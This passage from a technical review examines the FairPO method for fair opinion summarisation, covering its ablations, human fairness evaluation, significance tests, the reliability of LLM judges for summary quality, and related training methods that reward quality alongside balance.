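| Documents removed, FairPO weights (FairPO) | 4.39 | 0.39 | 4.17 | 0.49 | 4.15 | 0.46 |

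The weights seem to work as Li and colleagues intended. Adding them to plain DPO lowered CP for all three models, by 0.21 for Llama, 0.11 for Mistral and 0.37 for Gemma.

The evidence for removing documents is weaker. Li and colleagues introduced this step to lower EC, but with the ordinary objective it lowered EC only slightly for Llama and Gemma and raised it slightly for Mistral. The weights alone also had mixed effects on EC. Only the combination lowered EC for every model, by 0.10 to 0.29. The stronger contrast between the two summaries may make the weights more effective, or the pattern may be chance. For Llama, FairPO's advantage over plain DPO on EC ranged from 0.10 to 0.33 across the three splits, so one split is not enough to establish differences of this size. For each model, that advantage was smallest on the first split, which the ablations used, so they may understate what the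 additions contribute.

Gemma was an exception. Its CP was 0.31 without removing documents, compared with 0.46 for full FairPO. CP was better on all three datasets, although more than half of the difference came from MITweet. EC was slightly worse, at 4.26 instead of 4.15. A developer who cared mainly about systematic bias in Gemma might therefore do better with random samples, which are also simpler to produce.

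A further ablation tested the simpler objective, which puts the two weights directly into the DPO loss. Compared with full FairPO, it raised CP by 0.25 for Llama, 0.16 for Mistral and 0.12 for Gemma, and EC by 0.03, 0.08 and 0.29 respectively. FairPO's use of the unweighted margin therefore seems to help, though this evidence also comes from one split.

### Training and testing on the same measure

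Li and colleagues used EC both to choose FairPO's training pairs and to judge the result. A metric's flaws can influence training, and the effects may then look like progress when measured with the same metric. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025), a study of machine translation, calls this problem *metric interference*.

Suppose the entailment model detects the complaint "it broke" but often misses "the hinge gave way after a week". A candidate summary with the first wording gets credit for covering the critics, so its EC is lower and it becomes the chosen summary. A candidate with the second wording may be just as balanced but be rejected. After enough such pairs, the summarisation model learns to use the wording that the entailment model detects. Its EC improves, though readers learn no more about the critics' views than before. Testing on new products does not expose the problem, because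 the entailment model makes the same mistakes there.

Plain DPO and OPTune also trained on pairs chosen by EC, so their EC scores are fairly comparable with FairPO's, but the untuned and prompted models did not have this advantage. For CP, only FairPO tracked imbalances across the corpus during training. Its lead in CP is consistent with the weights reducing systematic bias, but the model could also have gained that lead by learning to exploit errors in the coverage estimates.

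Rescoring the existing summaries with a different entailment model would be an easy check. Li and colleagues did this for untuned models in the coverage paper, and the CP rankings on Amazon agreed well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.94. This is somewhat reassuring, since FairPO's largest gains are on Amazon. But training can exploit errors specific to one entailment model, so the agreement might not hold for tuned models. The FairPO study reports neither this check nor results for proportional representation. Its only evidence of fairness that doesn't rely on an entailment model comes from human annotators.

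### The human comparison

For each of the three models, Li and colleagues randomly selected ten Amazon products and paired a summary from the FairPO-tuned version with one from the version tuned with plain DPO. Three crowdworkers judged each of the 30 pairs. To simplify the task, Li and colleagues used only products without neutral reviews and provided lists of the positive and negative opinions, which GPT-4o-mini had extracted.

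The annotators judged fairness by comparing the proportions of positive and negative opinions that each summary mentioned. In the example from the instructions, one summary covers 80% of the negative opinions and 50% of the positive ones, while the other covers 60% of the negative and 70% of the positive. The second is fairer because the gap is 10 points instead of 30. The instructions allowed annotators to call two summaries similar only if they were really equally fair.

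Annotators judged FairPO's summary fairer in 18 of 30 pairs and plain DPO's fairer in 9, while the other 3 had no winner. The annotators' kappa was 0.40. With three possible answers, this means that two annotators agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

Li and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, with p below 0.05. They used the bootstrap resampling method from Koehn's *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (2004). The method repeatedly draws a sample of the same size from the observed results, allowing repeats, and records which system wins. A system that wins in at least 95% of the samples counts as significantly better. Redrawing 30 pairs from FairPO's 18 wins, 9 losses and 3 ties puts plain DPO ahead about 3% of the time. Counting tied samples against FairPO raises the figure to between 4% and 5%, just below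 the 5% threshold.

An exact two-sided sign test, which ignores ties, gives a p-value of about 0.12. This is the probability that two equally fair methods would split 27 decided pairs at least as unevenly as 18 to 9. The bootstrap result differs partly because it counts only the cases in which plain DPO does better, whereas the sign test counts an equally large lead for either method. A one-sided sign test would give about 0.06.

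The rest of the difference comes from the tests' different starting points. The sign test assumes that the methods are equal, while the bootstrap starts from the observed two-to-one result and measures how much it varies. Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2014) note in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation* that Koehn's bootstrap method "makes no attempt to simulate the null hypothesis distribution", the results expected if the systems were equal. In their experiments, three kinds of test still led to nearly identical conclusions, but those experiments compared translation systems on much larger test sets. Koehn demonstrated the bootstrap on sets of 300 sentences, ten times as many items as Li and colleagues had.

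The human evaluation favours FairPO but does not establish that it is fairer. FairPO won two-thirds of the decided pairs, but a 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 48% to 81%. If the true share is two-thirds, a study would need around 70 decided pairs to have an 80% chance of a significant result on a two-sided sign test. Ten pairs per model are also too few to show whether FairPO helped all three. The annotators saw no summaries from the untuned models or from OPTune, so their choices provide no evidence of how FairPO compares with either.

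The test is still useful because it measures something different from EC. The annotators counted distinct opinions, whereas EC measures how well the summary covers each review. In the earlier kettle example, the reviews contain four positive facts and two faults. A summary with two of each has almost perfect EC, but it mentions 50% of the positive opinions and 100% of the negative ones. A summary with three positive facts and one fault has much worse EC, but its proportions are closer together, at 75% and 50%, so it would be fairer under the annotators' instructions. FairPO's lead in the human comparison is therefore unlikely to be only a by-product of training on EC.

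The lists of opinions also introduce errors. GPT-4o-mini listed four negative opinions about a handbag shown in the instructions, two of which were that the bag looked cheap. A summary that mentions only that complaint covers two of four negative opinions, or 50%, but an annotator who merges the duplicates would count one of three, or 33%. The instructions warned about such duplicates, but different ways of handling them may explain some of the disagreement between annotators.

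Counting opinions also misses how a summary describes the overall balance. Li and colleagues print two Mistral summaries of reviews of a tablet. Both mention weak battery life and a defective unit, but plain DPO's version calls the reviews "generally positive", while FairPO's calls them "mixed". The paper does not include the reviews, so readers can't tell which description is accurate. EC could encourage "mixed" even when it is wrong. A favourable review might imply "generally positive", which would add to the coverage of positive reviews, but no single review implies "mixed". If most buyers liked the tablet, its seller would have the same grievance about FairPO's wording as the Amazon sellers had.

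The comparison provides no evidence about quality, because the instructions told annotators to disregard coherence and factuality. One handbag summary in the instructions says a reviewer described the bag as "donated" after use, but the reviewer disliked the bag so much that they gave it away after wearing it once. An annotator following the instructions would not have marked the summary down for this inaccuracy.

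## Paired comparisons of summary quality before and after tuning

FairPO's objective does not reward good writing, so Li and colleagues tested the quality of its summaries separately. An LLM judge, Prometheus 2 (7B), compared the tuned and untuned models' summaries of the same sources and picked the better one on each of fluency, relevance and factuality. Li and colleagues ran the same test on plain DPO, OPTune and prompting.

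### The judging procedure

In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) made the judge from Mistral 7B. They trained one copy to score single texts from 1 to 5 and another to choose between two texts, then merged the two sets of weights. The training examples covered 1,000 criteria, so a user can ask about a specific quality such as fluency. When choosing between two texts, the judge writes a short comparison and then answers "A" or "B", with no option to declare a tie.

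LLM judges may favour a text because of its position in the prompt, a fault known as position bias. Li and colleagues therefore ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the texts, and counted only the pairs on which the two verdicts agreed. They report the net win rate, the percentage of comparisons the tuned model wins minus the percentage it loses.

Li and colleagues seem to have counted pairs with inconsistent verdicts as ties. All 36 published net win rates match multiples of 1/900 after rounding, which fits 300 test sets from each of the three datasets. If they had dropped those pairs, the total would have varied between comparisons. A total of 900 also suggests that the quality results come from only one of the three data splits.

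FairPO's net win rate of 5.78 for Llama's fluency means 52 more wins than losses across 900 pairs. If the judge was consistent on 60% of pairs, there were 296 wins, 244 losses and 360 pairs without a winner. Li and colleagues do not report the share of consistent pairs. It must be at least 51% in one comparison, because the net loss there was 51.44 points, and a judge that guessed at random would give consistent verdicts half the time. The calculations below assume 60%.

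### Net win rates

A positive value means that the judge preferred the tuned or specially prompted model's summaries to those of the untuned model with its ordinary prompt.

| Model | Quality | Prompting | Plain DPO | OPTune | FairPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fluency | −15.33 | 7.56 | 1.00 | 5.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Relevance | −19.22 | 8.33 | 0.44 | 3.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factuality | −24.44 | 2.78 | −6.89 | 2.89 |
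| Mistral 7B | Fluency | −0.44 | 5.11 | −0.78 | 2.11 |
| Mistral 7B | Relevance | −6.00 | 11.56 | 6.78 | 5.33 |
| Mistral 7B | Factuality | −5.56 | 11.56 | 8.89 | 9.11 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fluency | −42.67 | 5.11 | 7.00 | 11.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Relevance | −50.78 | 1.11 | 11.67 | 16.11 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Factuality | −51.44 | 8.67 | 11.67 | 9.44 |

FairPO and plain DPO both have positive net win rates in all nine rows. These results are not independent, because the same judge assessed the same summaries for all three qualities. If tuning had no effect and the verdicts on the three qualities always agreed, a method would still have a one in eight chance of positive results in all nine rows.

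To estimate the margin of error, let $d$ be the share of pairs with a winner, $n$ the net win rate as a fraction, and $N$ the number of pairs. The standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{d - n^2}{N}}$$

With 900 pairs, a winner picked in 60% of them, and a small net win rate, the standard error of the net win rate is about 2.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 5.1 points either way. The margin would be 4.1 points if the judge picked a winner in 40% of pairs and 5.8 if it did so in 80%. Six of FairPO's nine results exceed 5.1 points, all except Llama's relevance and factuality and Mistral's fluency.

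Li and colleagues tested the differences for statistical significance with the same bootstrap method they used for the human comparison of fairness. They conclude that FairPO's summaries are comparable in quality to the originals. Their table caption goes too far in stating that FairPO "does not affect summary quality", because Gemma's relevance showed a net gain of 16 points and the smaller results do not rule out modest losses.

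The gains are surprising because the training pairs contained no quality labels. The untuned models may have been below the frontier, with room to improve in both fairness and quality. Or the judge may give higher scores to the phrasing typical of balanced summaries, such as "some users" followed by "while others".

OPTune's result for Llama suggests that fairness training can reduce factuality, although fairness alone cannot explain the loss. Its net win rate for factuality was −6.89, compared with 2.78 for plain DPO, and the two methods differ only in how much weight they give each pair. But FairPO reached almost the same EC on Llama with a factuality score nearly ten points higher than OPTune's. OPTune also had positive factuality scores on Mistral and Gemma.

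Prompting produced the worst summaries in almost every row, with especially large losses on Gemma. It isn't clear why describing the mix of opinions in the prompt would make Gemma's writing so much less fluent. The prompted summaries may have had some other feature, such as a sentence listing the proportions, that lowered all three of the judge's ratings. Li and colleagues do not print any of these summaries, so readers cannot check this.

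The results also combine all three datasets. Separate results, with 300 pairs per dataset, would each have a margin of error of about 8.8 points, but they could show losses that are not visible in the combined results. For example, Llama's relevance score of 3.11 could combine a loss of 10 points on Amazon reviews with gains of about 10 on both sets of tweets. FairPO changed fairness most on the Amazon reviews, so a trade-off might well be strongest there.

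### FairPO and plain DPO

FairPO's quality scores were lower than plain DPO's in five of the six rows for Llama and Mistral, and higher in all three rows for Gemma. The averages over all nine rows were almost the same, at 7.3 for FairPO and 6.9 for plain DPO.

The largest deficits were in relevance, at 5.2 points for Llama and 6.2 for Mistral. This fits the theory that a fairer summary must leave out some widely shared points. But Gemma's relevance was 15 points higher with FairPO than with plain DPO, although FairPO also lowered its EC further. If the two results for a model were statistically independent, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 7.2 points. The true margin is probably smaller, since both methods were presumably compared with the same untuned summaries. The deficits for Llama and Mistral could therefore be due to chance, while Gemma's gain is less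 likely to be.

One of the printed examples illustrates how relevance could suffer. Llama's summary of a hair-removal product after plain DPO mentions bending, crookedness and difficulty removing hair. Its summary after FairPO mentions weak tips and says that the product is hard to use, but ends with the comment that it "may not be suitable for all purposes", which applies to nearly any product. The Gemma example favours FairPO, whose summary of a bed topper includes details about air mattresses and back pain that plain DPO's lacks. Single examples cannot establish a pattern, but they indicate what a relevance judge would have to notice.

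Because Li and colleagues did not compare the two methods' summaries directly for quality, these scores could even put the methods in the wrong order, as in this invented case with three products and quality ratings from 1 to 5:

| Product | Untuned | Plain DPO | FairPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Plain DPO beats the untuned model on two of three products and FairPO beats it on only one, yet FairPO beats plain DPO on two of the three. This can happen because a paired comparison records which summary won but not by how much. A direct comparison would need no more training or test data. For each model, the judge would make 5,400 choices, comparing 900 pairs on three qualities in both orders.

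### Testing that quality is no worse

The absence of a significant loss is weak evidence that no loss occurred, because a small study may fail to detect one. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives formulas for how large a difference a paired test can reliably detect. The number of pairs required is

$$N^\star = \left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

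Here $\delta$ is the true difference and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the result for one pair, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, the two $z$ values add up to 2.80. With 900 pairs, 60% of them not tied, the smallest true loss with an 80% chance of detection is 7.2 points. The test would miss a true loss of 5 points about half the time.

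A non-inferiority test checks whether any loss in summary quality after tuning is acceptably small. Researchers decide in advance on the largest loss they would accept, such as a net win rate of −5 points. They then assume the true loss is at least that large and check whether the data contradict this. The tuned system passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the net win rate lies above −5 points.

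| Result | Net win rate | 95% interval | Significant loss? | Passes a 5-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairPO, Gemma relevance | 16.1 | 11.2 to 21.1 | No | Yes |
| FairPO, Llama factuality | 2.9 | −2.2 to 7.9 | No | Yes |
| FairPO, Mistral fluency | 2.1 | −2.9 to 7.2 | No | Yes |
| OPTune, Mistral fluency | −0.8 | −5.8 to 4.3 | No | No |
| OPTune, Llama factuality | −6.9 | −11.9 to −1.8 | Yes | No |

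OPTune's result for Mistral's fluency shows how the two standards differ. The loss isn't statistically significant, but the data don't rule out a loss of more than 5 points.

FairPO's lowest score is for Mistral's fluency, so all nine of its results would pass. They would still pass if the judge had decided every pair, since the interval for Mistral's fluency would then start at −4.4. For this judge's preferences, the evidence for FairPO is therefore better than a mere failure to find a loss. But nobody fixed a margin before the experiment, and a margin chosen after seeing the results is less convincing. With a 2-point margin, FairPO would fail on two of the nine results, Llama's factuality and Mistral's fluency.

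The right margin depends on how a loss would affect readers. A net loss of 5 points means that, in every 1,000 summaries, 50 more became worse than became better. A shop might tolerate this for fluency if the summaries were only slightly clumsier. For factuality, the same loss could mean 50 more summaries with invented defects. Net win rates don't show how serious an error is, so a count of unsupported statements would also be useful.

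Stricter margins require many more comparisons. The following table assumes that tuning has no true effect and that the judge decides 60% of pairs.

| Largest acceptable net loss | Pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing | Chance of passing with 900 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 470 | 97% |
| 5 points | 1,900 | 49% |
| 2 points | 11,800 | 12% |

With 900 pairs, a method that does not harm summary quality would fail a 5-point test about half the time. FairPO passes comfortably in most rows because its measured scores are above zero. Researchers use margins as narrow as 2 points elsewhere. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) applies a 2-point margin to a pair of coding agents that solved 79.2% and 78.8% of 500 tasks, and treats any smaller gap as insufficient to support a claim that either is better.

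### How often the judge is right

All these intervals describe the judge's preferences, which may differ from those of readers. Kim and colleagues compared Prometheus 2's choices with human judgements of chatbot answers. Leaving out ties, the 7B version picked the same answer as people in 70.8% of cases on MT Bench and 75.1% on Auto-J Eval. The Mistral model without Prometheus 2's training agreed with people in 63.8% and 60.9% of cases, respectively. Both benchmarks contain general questions and instructions, so the figures may not hold for fifty-word summaries of conflicting reviews.

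*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) tested metrics on a task closer to FairPO's. The summaries in its benchmark present one political side's arguments, based on several articles. Annotators marked the most important passages in 50 source texts, and a language model rewrote these passages as short key points. Ri and colleagues then built 370 summaries by mixing true key points with false ones, which either reversed a claim in a source or came from the opposing side. Since they knew what each summary contained, they could calculate its faithfulness as the share of its key points that were true.

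Each metric was assessed by how well its scores correlated with the true values and by how often it gave the higher score to the better of two summaries of the same source.

| Metric for faithfulness | Correlation | Better summary picked |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.706 | 53.7% |
| AlignScore | 0.650 | 77.3% |
| UniEval | 0.629 | 76.8% |
| MiniCheck | 0.578 | 74.7% |
| ROUGE-L (precision) | 0.333 | 71.4% |
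| SummaC | −0.016 | 31.5% |

On faithfulness, the LLM judge had the best correlation but picked the better summary in a pair barely more often than chance. Even ROUGE-L, which only compares wording, did considerably better on pairs. Ri and colleagues chose AlignScore over the LLM judge to measure faithfulness in their later experiments. On coverage, or how many of the key points a summary included, an LLM judge picked the better summary 73.9% of the time.

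The judge's poor result may partly reflect its coarse scale. It scored each summary separately, and if it used whole numbers from 1 to 5, as the coverage judge did, many pairs would have tied, leaving no way to identify the better summary. Ties might also explain why SummaC falls so far below 50%, the score expected from random guessing. Prometheus must choose between two texts and has special training for this, so it may well do better than 54%. But Ri and colleagues' judge was a Mistral 7B without this special training, a close relative of Prometheus, and it could read the sources. The errors in their benchmark were also fairly blatant, and a 7B judge might find it harder to spot a subtle mistake like the one about the donated handbag.

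Errors by the judge make true differences look smaller. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the probabilities that the judge picks the better summary in each of the two presentation orders. The probability that it is right both times minus the probability that it is wrong both times is $a_1 + a_2 - 1$, even if its errors in the two orders are related. If the judge is equally accurate whichever system wrote the better summary, the measured net win rate is the true one multiplied by this difference.

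| Judge's accuracy in each order | Share of the true difference that remains | Measured result of a true 20-point loss | True loss behind a measured 5-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.54 | −10.8 | 9.3 points |
| 71% | 0.42 | −8.4 | 11.9 points |
| 54% | 0.08 | −1.6 | 62.5 points |

At 54% accuracy, the test could hardly detect even a severe loss. At 71%, which is about what Prometheus achieved on MT Bench, it would remain informative, but the intervals would be more than twice as wide. The lower limit would fall from −2.9 to about −7 for Mistral's fluency and from −2.2 to about −5.2 for Llama's factuality. FairPO would then pass a 5-point margin in seven of the nine rows instead of all nine.

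Random errors by the judge shrink measured gains as well as losses, so an unbiased judge would tend to understate any real improvement. Judging errors could explain FairPO's consistently positive results only if the judge were biased towards some feature of the tuned summaries.

### What the judge could read

A judge can only check factuality if it has the sources. Li and colleagues do not print the prompt they gave Prometheus, so it isn't certain that Prometheus had them. The template for paired comparisons in the model's documentation, prometheus-eval's *prometheus-7b-v2.0*, has spaces for an instruction, two responses, a reference answer and a criterion. It has no separate space for source documents, but the instruction can include them. The original summarisation prompt contains all the reviews, followed by a request for a summary of about 50 words. If Li and colleagues used that prompt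 as the instruction, which would be the natural choice, the judge had the sources.

If the judge's prompt contained only a short instruction and not the source text, the factuality verdicts would measure how plausible each summary sounded. A summary that confidently invented a detail might then beat one that accurately reported a surprising complaint. Publishing the prompt would show whether it included the source text.

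The template also has a field for a reference answer, but the FairPO datasets don't include reference answers. This is probably a minor problem, because Kim and colleagues also tested paired comparisons without them.

### Biases that remain after swapping the order

Swapping the order of the summaries prevents position bias from producing a false winner, but it makes the test less sensitive. A judge that always chose the first summary would contradict itself on every pair, and every method would have a net win rate of zero. This is another reason the share of decided pairs matters.

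*Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments* found that an LLM judge's preferences can also change and become lopsided when the instruction is reworded, even if its meaning stays the same. Running the FairPO comparisons with several wordings would show whether the small positive results depend on a particular one. Research on judge bias continued in 2026 with *FairJudge*, which proposed a judge designed to be less biased and more consistent.

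If the judge gives longer summaries higher scores, a method could also raise its scores just by making the model write more. Li and colleagues adjusted their prompts so that summaries averaged 50 words, but they do not report average lengths after tuning. In the printed examples, FairPO's summary is about 11 words longer than plain DPO's for Gemma, where FairPO had better quality scores, and about 8 words shorter for Mistral, where FairPO had worse ones. For Llama, FairPO's summary is about 6 words longer, but its fluency and relevance scores were lower. One summary per model is too little to show whether length affected the scores. Average lengths would be easy to report, and comparing only summaries of similar length would remove most of the concern.

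The judge model is related to Mistral, so it may show self-preference, a tendency to favour text like its own. This is unlikely to explain FairPO's positive results on Mistral, because both summaries in those pairs come from Mistral and the untuned one is presumably closer to the judge's style. Self-preference would more likely count against the tuned summary. For Llama and Gemma, it could favour the tuned summaries only if tuning made their writing more like Mistral's.

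A judge's preference for balanced phrasing would be harder to separate from quality. The judge may rate a summary that mentions both praise and complaints as more relevant or trustworthy, even when nearly all buyers were satisfied. Fairness training would then raise quality scores without making the summaries more useful. To test this, researchers could group the pairs by the mix of opinions in the sources and check whether the tuned summaries also win when opinion is almost unanimous.

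Human ratings would provide a more direct test, but no one has rated the FairPO study's summaries for quality, because its annotators judged only fairness. A human comparison of quality on the same 30 pairs would have had a margin of error of about 28 points, so it could have detected only a drastic change. Showing that tuning lowers quality by no more than 10 points would take about 470 pairs. Researchers could instead use a smaller sample to check the judge. With 200 pairs that people had already rated, they could estimate its accuracy to within about 6 points and use that estimate to correct the existing net win rates.

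## Training experiments that reward quality alongside balance

FairPO rewards only fairness. Other researchers have rewarded quality as well, and one team then removed the quality rewards to see the effect. These experiments can come closer than FairPO to showing how much quality is lost when balance improves, though they use older models or have a goal other than balance between groups.

### Polarity calibration

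In *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*, Lei, Song and colleagues (2024) found that summarisation models tend to exaggerate the majority view. When most reviews of a product are favourable, the summary is often even more so. They trained a model to match the average sentiment of its sources, an aim close to proportional representation.

They started with Flan-T5-large, a Google model with fewer than a billion parameters, and taught it to imitate summaries written by people. They then applied reinforcement learning with a *policy gradient*, which adjusts the probability of each summary the model writes according to its reward. The reward for a summary $S$ of documents $D$ has three parts:

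$$R(D,S) = 1.0\,R_P(D,S) + 0.5\,R_C(D,S) + 0.2\,R_L(S)$$

The polarity reward, $R_P$, is the negative of the difference in polarity between the summary and its sources. A classifier estimates the probability that each sentence is positive, and a text's polarity is the average of these probabilities. If the reviews average 0.72 and the summary 0.98, the reward is −0.26. The content reward, $R_C$, is an estimate from 0 to 1 of how similar the summary's meaning is to that of the sources. The language reward, $R_L$, is the estimated probability that the summary is grammatical.

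Under these weights, moving the summary's polarity 0.1 closer to that of the sources offsets a loss of 0.2 in similarity or 0.5 in the grammar score.

Lei and colleagues tested the model on 200 Amazon products, each with up to 100 reviews and a reference summary from professional review websites. They also trained versions without some of the rewards. The polarity error in the table is the root mean squared difference between the summary's polarity and the reviews' polarity, so lower is better.

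| Training | Polarity error | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.2154 | 29.23 | 5.64 | 17.19 |
| Polarity reward | 0.1545 | 25.24 | 4.70 | 15.71 |
| Polarity and content rewards | 0.1839 | 28.13 | 5.22 | 16.68 |
| All three rewards | 0.1824 | 28.44 | 5.12 | 16.96 |

The polarity reward alone produced the best match in sentiment and the worst ROUGE scores. Adding the other two rewards recovered most of the lost ROUGE but erased almost half of the polarity improvement.

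These results also roughly show the shape of the frontier. Training with all three rewards lowered the polarity error by 0.033 and ROUGE-1 by 0.79 points. Training with the polarity reward alone lowered the error by a further 0.028, but ROUGE-1 fell by another 3.20 points. As in the kettle example, the loss of quality grew steeply as balance improved. Human-written summaries had a polarity error of 0.1794, which is about where the steep part of the curve begins, so a developer may have little reason to reduce the error further.

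However, Lei and colleagues' ablation did not include a model trained with only the content and language rewards. Imitation training had already fitted the model closely to the reference summaries, so almost any later training could pull it away from them and lower ROUGE. Some of the four-point loss may therefore come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from rewarding balance.

Training with all three rewards did little measurable harm to summary quality. T-tests at the 95% confidence level found a significant difference in polarity between this model and the imitation-only model, but none in ROUGE. On a second dataset, which groups three US news articles about the same event, the polarity error fell from 0.2162 to 0.1834, while ROUGE-1 fell only slightly, from 43.83 to 43.68. Lei and colleagues conclude that the method does not compromise content. But all four of their ROUGE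 measures fell on the Amazon reviews, and a non-significant test on 200 products cannot rule out a small loss.

The same classifier supplied the polarity reward and the polarity scores in the evaluation, so the improvement in polarity could partly reflect the classifier's mistakes. As an independent check, four specialists in language processing rated summaries from five systems without knowing which system had written them. On a scale where 0 is best, the polarity bias was 0.45 after imitation and 0.35 after training with all three rewards. The share of summaries without invented content and the share rated coherent both rose from 0.85 to 0.95, while fluency stayed at 0.95.

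Lei and colleagues do not state how many summaries the specialists rated. All the content and language scores are multiples of 0.05, which fits 20 judgements per system. If so, the rise from 0.85 to 0.95 is a difference of two judgements, far too few to show that quality improved or even stayed the same. One printed example also suggests that the ratings were lenient. The calibrated summary of a pair of hiking boots adds a complaint about blisters that the earlier summary lacked, but it mentions good arch support twice and still received full marks for avoiding redundancy.

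### What a lower ROUGE score means

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with the reference summary, ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. In its simplest form, the score is the share of the reference that the summary reproduces.

ROUGE scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference, so it is a poor test of factuality and penalises accurate summaries that use different words. Suppose the reference is "The kettle boils quickly but the lid leaks." The summary "The kettle boils quickly but the lid fits" contains seven of its eight words but reverses the complaint, while "It heats water fast, although water escapes from the lid" is accurate but contains only two. Lei and colleagues also note that a summary containing only the majority opinion can score well.

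In their own results, GPT-4 scored 23.06 on ROUGE-1 for the Amazon reviews, below even the polarity-only version of Flan-T5. GPT-4 had no training on the style of these references, which list a verdict, advantages and disadvantages, so its lower score probably doesn't mean it wrote worse summaries than the much smaller model. A fall in ROUGE after tuning could likewise reflect a change of style.

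ROUGE can also fall when factuality improves, even if the model isn't retrained. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) compares rules for selecting sentences from a pool of machine-generated candidates. When the language model BART generated the candidates, changing the selection rule raised AlignScore, a measure of factual consistency, from 93.0 to 94.6 on news articles but lowered ROUGE-1 from 41.5 to 39.2. A larger pool of candidates improved factuality further and strengthened the trade-off with ROUGE.

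The four-point loss in the polarity experiment is still a warning sign. Nearly three-quarters of it disappeared when Lei and colleagues also rewarded similarity to the sources, which might not have happened if only the style had changed. But without human ratings of the polarity-only summaries, it isn't clear how much worse readers would have found them.

### Policy gradients on newer models

When Li and colleagues adapted this method as a baseline for FairPO, it barely improved Llama's scores, lowering EC from 5.14 to 5.07 and CP from 1.30 to 1.27. Training Mistral and Gemma this way was so unstable, even after they lowered the learning rate from one millionth to one billionth, that they gave up.

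The adapted version differed from the original in ways that could explain this. The original implementation also raises the probability of the human-written reference summary, which gives the model an example of good writing. The FairPO datasets have no reference summaries, so Li and colleagues dropped that part. They also trained *offline*, on a fixed collection of summaries, to make the comparison with DPO fairer.

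In offline policy-gradient training, which uses a fixed collection of summaries, the result depends on whether the rewards are positive or negative. Adding the same number to every reward changes the result, though it would make no difference on average if the model learned from fresh samples of its own text. If all the rewards are negative, as polarity rewards are, every update makes the stored summaries less probable without determining what should replace them. If all the rewards are positive, the model mostly learns to repeat what it already writes. Negative rewards could account for the instability and positive rewards for Llama's lack of progress, but Li and colleagues do not describe the rewards in enough detail to tell. They also trained Llama with a learning rate 50 times smaller than the one they used for DPO.

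The weak result is therefore not much evidence against rewarding quality in newer models. It also does not show what such rewards would preserve, because Li and colleagues did not publish quality comparisons for this baseline. DPO avoids the reward-sign problem because it uses only the difference in reward between two summaries.

### Pairs ranked by coverage and faithfulness

Ri and colleagues included quality in their preference pairs. Given political articles from the left and the right, a model had to summarise one side's view in a sentence. The summaries had to do well on coverage and faithfulness, the two qualities in the researchers' benchmark of metrics.

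Ri and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the FairPO study. The model generated several summaries of each input, and a second language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, scored them for coverage and faithfulness. Higher-scoring summaries became the chosen texts for DPO, and lower-scoring ones became the rejected texts. They repeated this cycle ten times, training the model on its own latest output each time. They also tested *reranking*, which skips the training and picks the best of nine summaries from the untuned model.

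Students of political science then marked the key points in the articles and in the summaries, producing 75 annotations for each method.

| Method | Coverage | Faithfulness | Key points included | Key points omitted | Unsupported points | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.347 | 0.642 | 1.338 | 3.059 | 0.765 | 40.8 |
| Reranking | 0.410 | 0.673 | 1.544 | 2.882 | 0.735 | 37.1 |
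| DPO on ranked summaries | 0.437 | 0.724 | 1.721 | 2.500 | 0.618 | 42.9 |

Coverage and faithfulness both improved. The tuned model included 29% more key points in summaries that were only 5% longer. The share of four-word sequences that were new rose slightly, from 93.0% before tuning to 95.3%, so the model did not achieve this by copying.

The gain in coverage over the untuned model is fairly solid. The difference is 0.38 key points, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.3 if the two sets of annotations are treated as independent. The fall of 0.15 unsupported points per summary is within its margin of error, as is the gain of 0.18 included points over reranking. Reranking accounts for more than two-thirds of the improvement in coverage, so the untuned model could already write fuller summaries but usually did not on the first attempt, as one would expect of a model below the frontier.

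To keep training separate from testing, Ri and colleagues used Qwen to rank the training summaries and a Mistral model and AlignScore for the automatic evaluation. When they ranked by ROUGE instead, both reranking and DPO did worse.

Better coverage of one perspective can create a gap between groups. If coverage of the left rose from 0.35 to 0.50 and coverage of the right from 0.35 to 0.38, the average would improve but a 12-point gap would open. Better coverage guarantees parity only when a summary contains everything that both sides said, and these summaries still left out more key points than they included. The experiment does show that DPO can improve content without reducing faithfulness when both determine the ranking. It is unclear whether this would still hold if the ranking also included EC.

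### Preference pairs for factual consistency

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) shows what can happen when preference tuning improves one quality and ignores the rest. Ye et al. trained models to avoid factual errors in one-sentence summaries of single news articles (the XSUM dataset) and Reddit posts (TL;DR).

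Ye and colleagues had the model write two similar summaries of each text and scored both with two metrics. SBERTScore measures similarity to the source, and SummaC estimates whether the source implies the summary. They discarded the 27% to 37% of pairs where the metrics disagreed about which summary was more accurate, and trained on the rest with DPO. Because the two summaries share most of their wording, the model has less opportunity to learn irrelevant differences in style.

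They evaluated the results with AlignScore, which they had not used for training, and asked GPT-4o-mini to choose the better summary overall for 500 texts from each dataset. The last column gives the share of these comparisons that the factuality-tuned model won against the model it was tuned from, with 50% meaning a draw.

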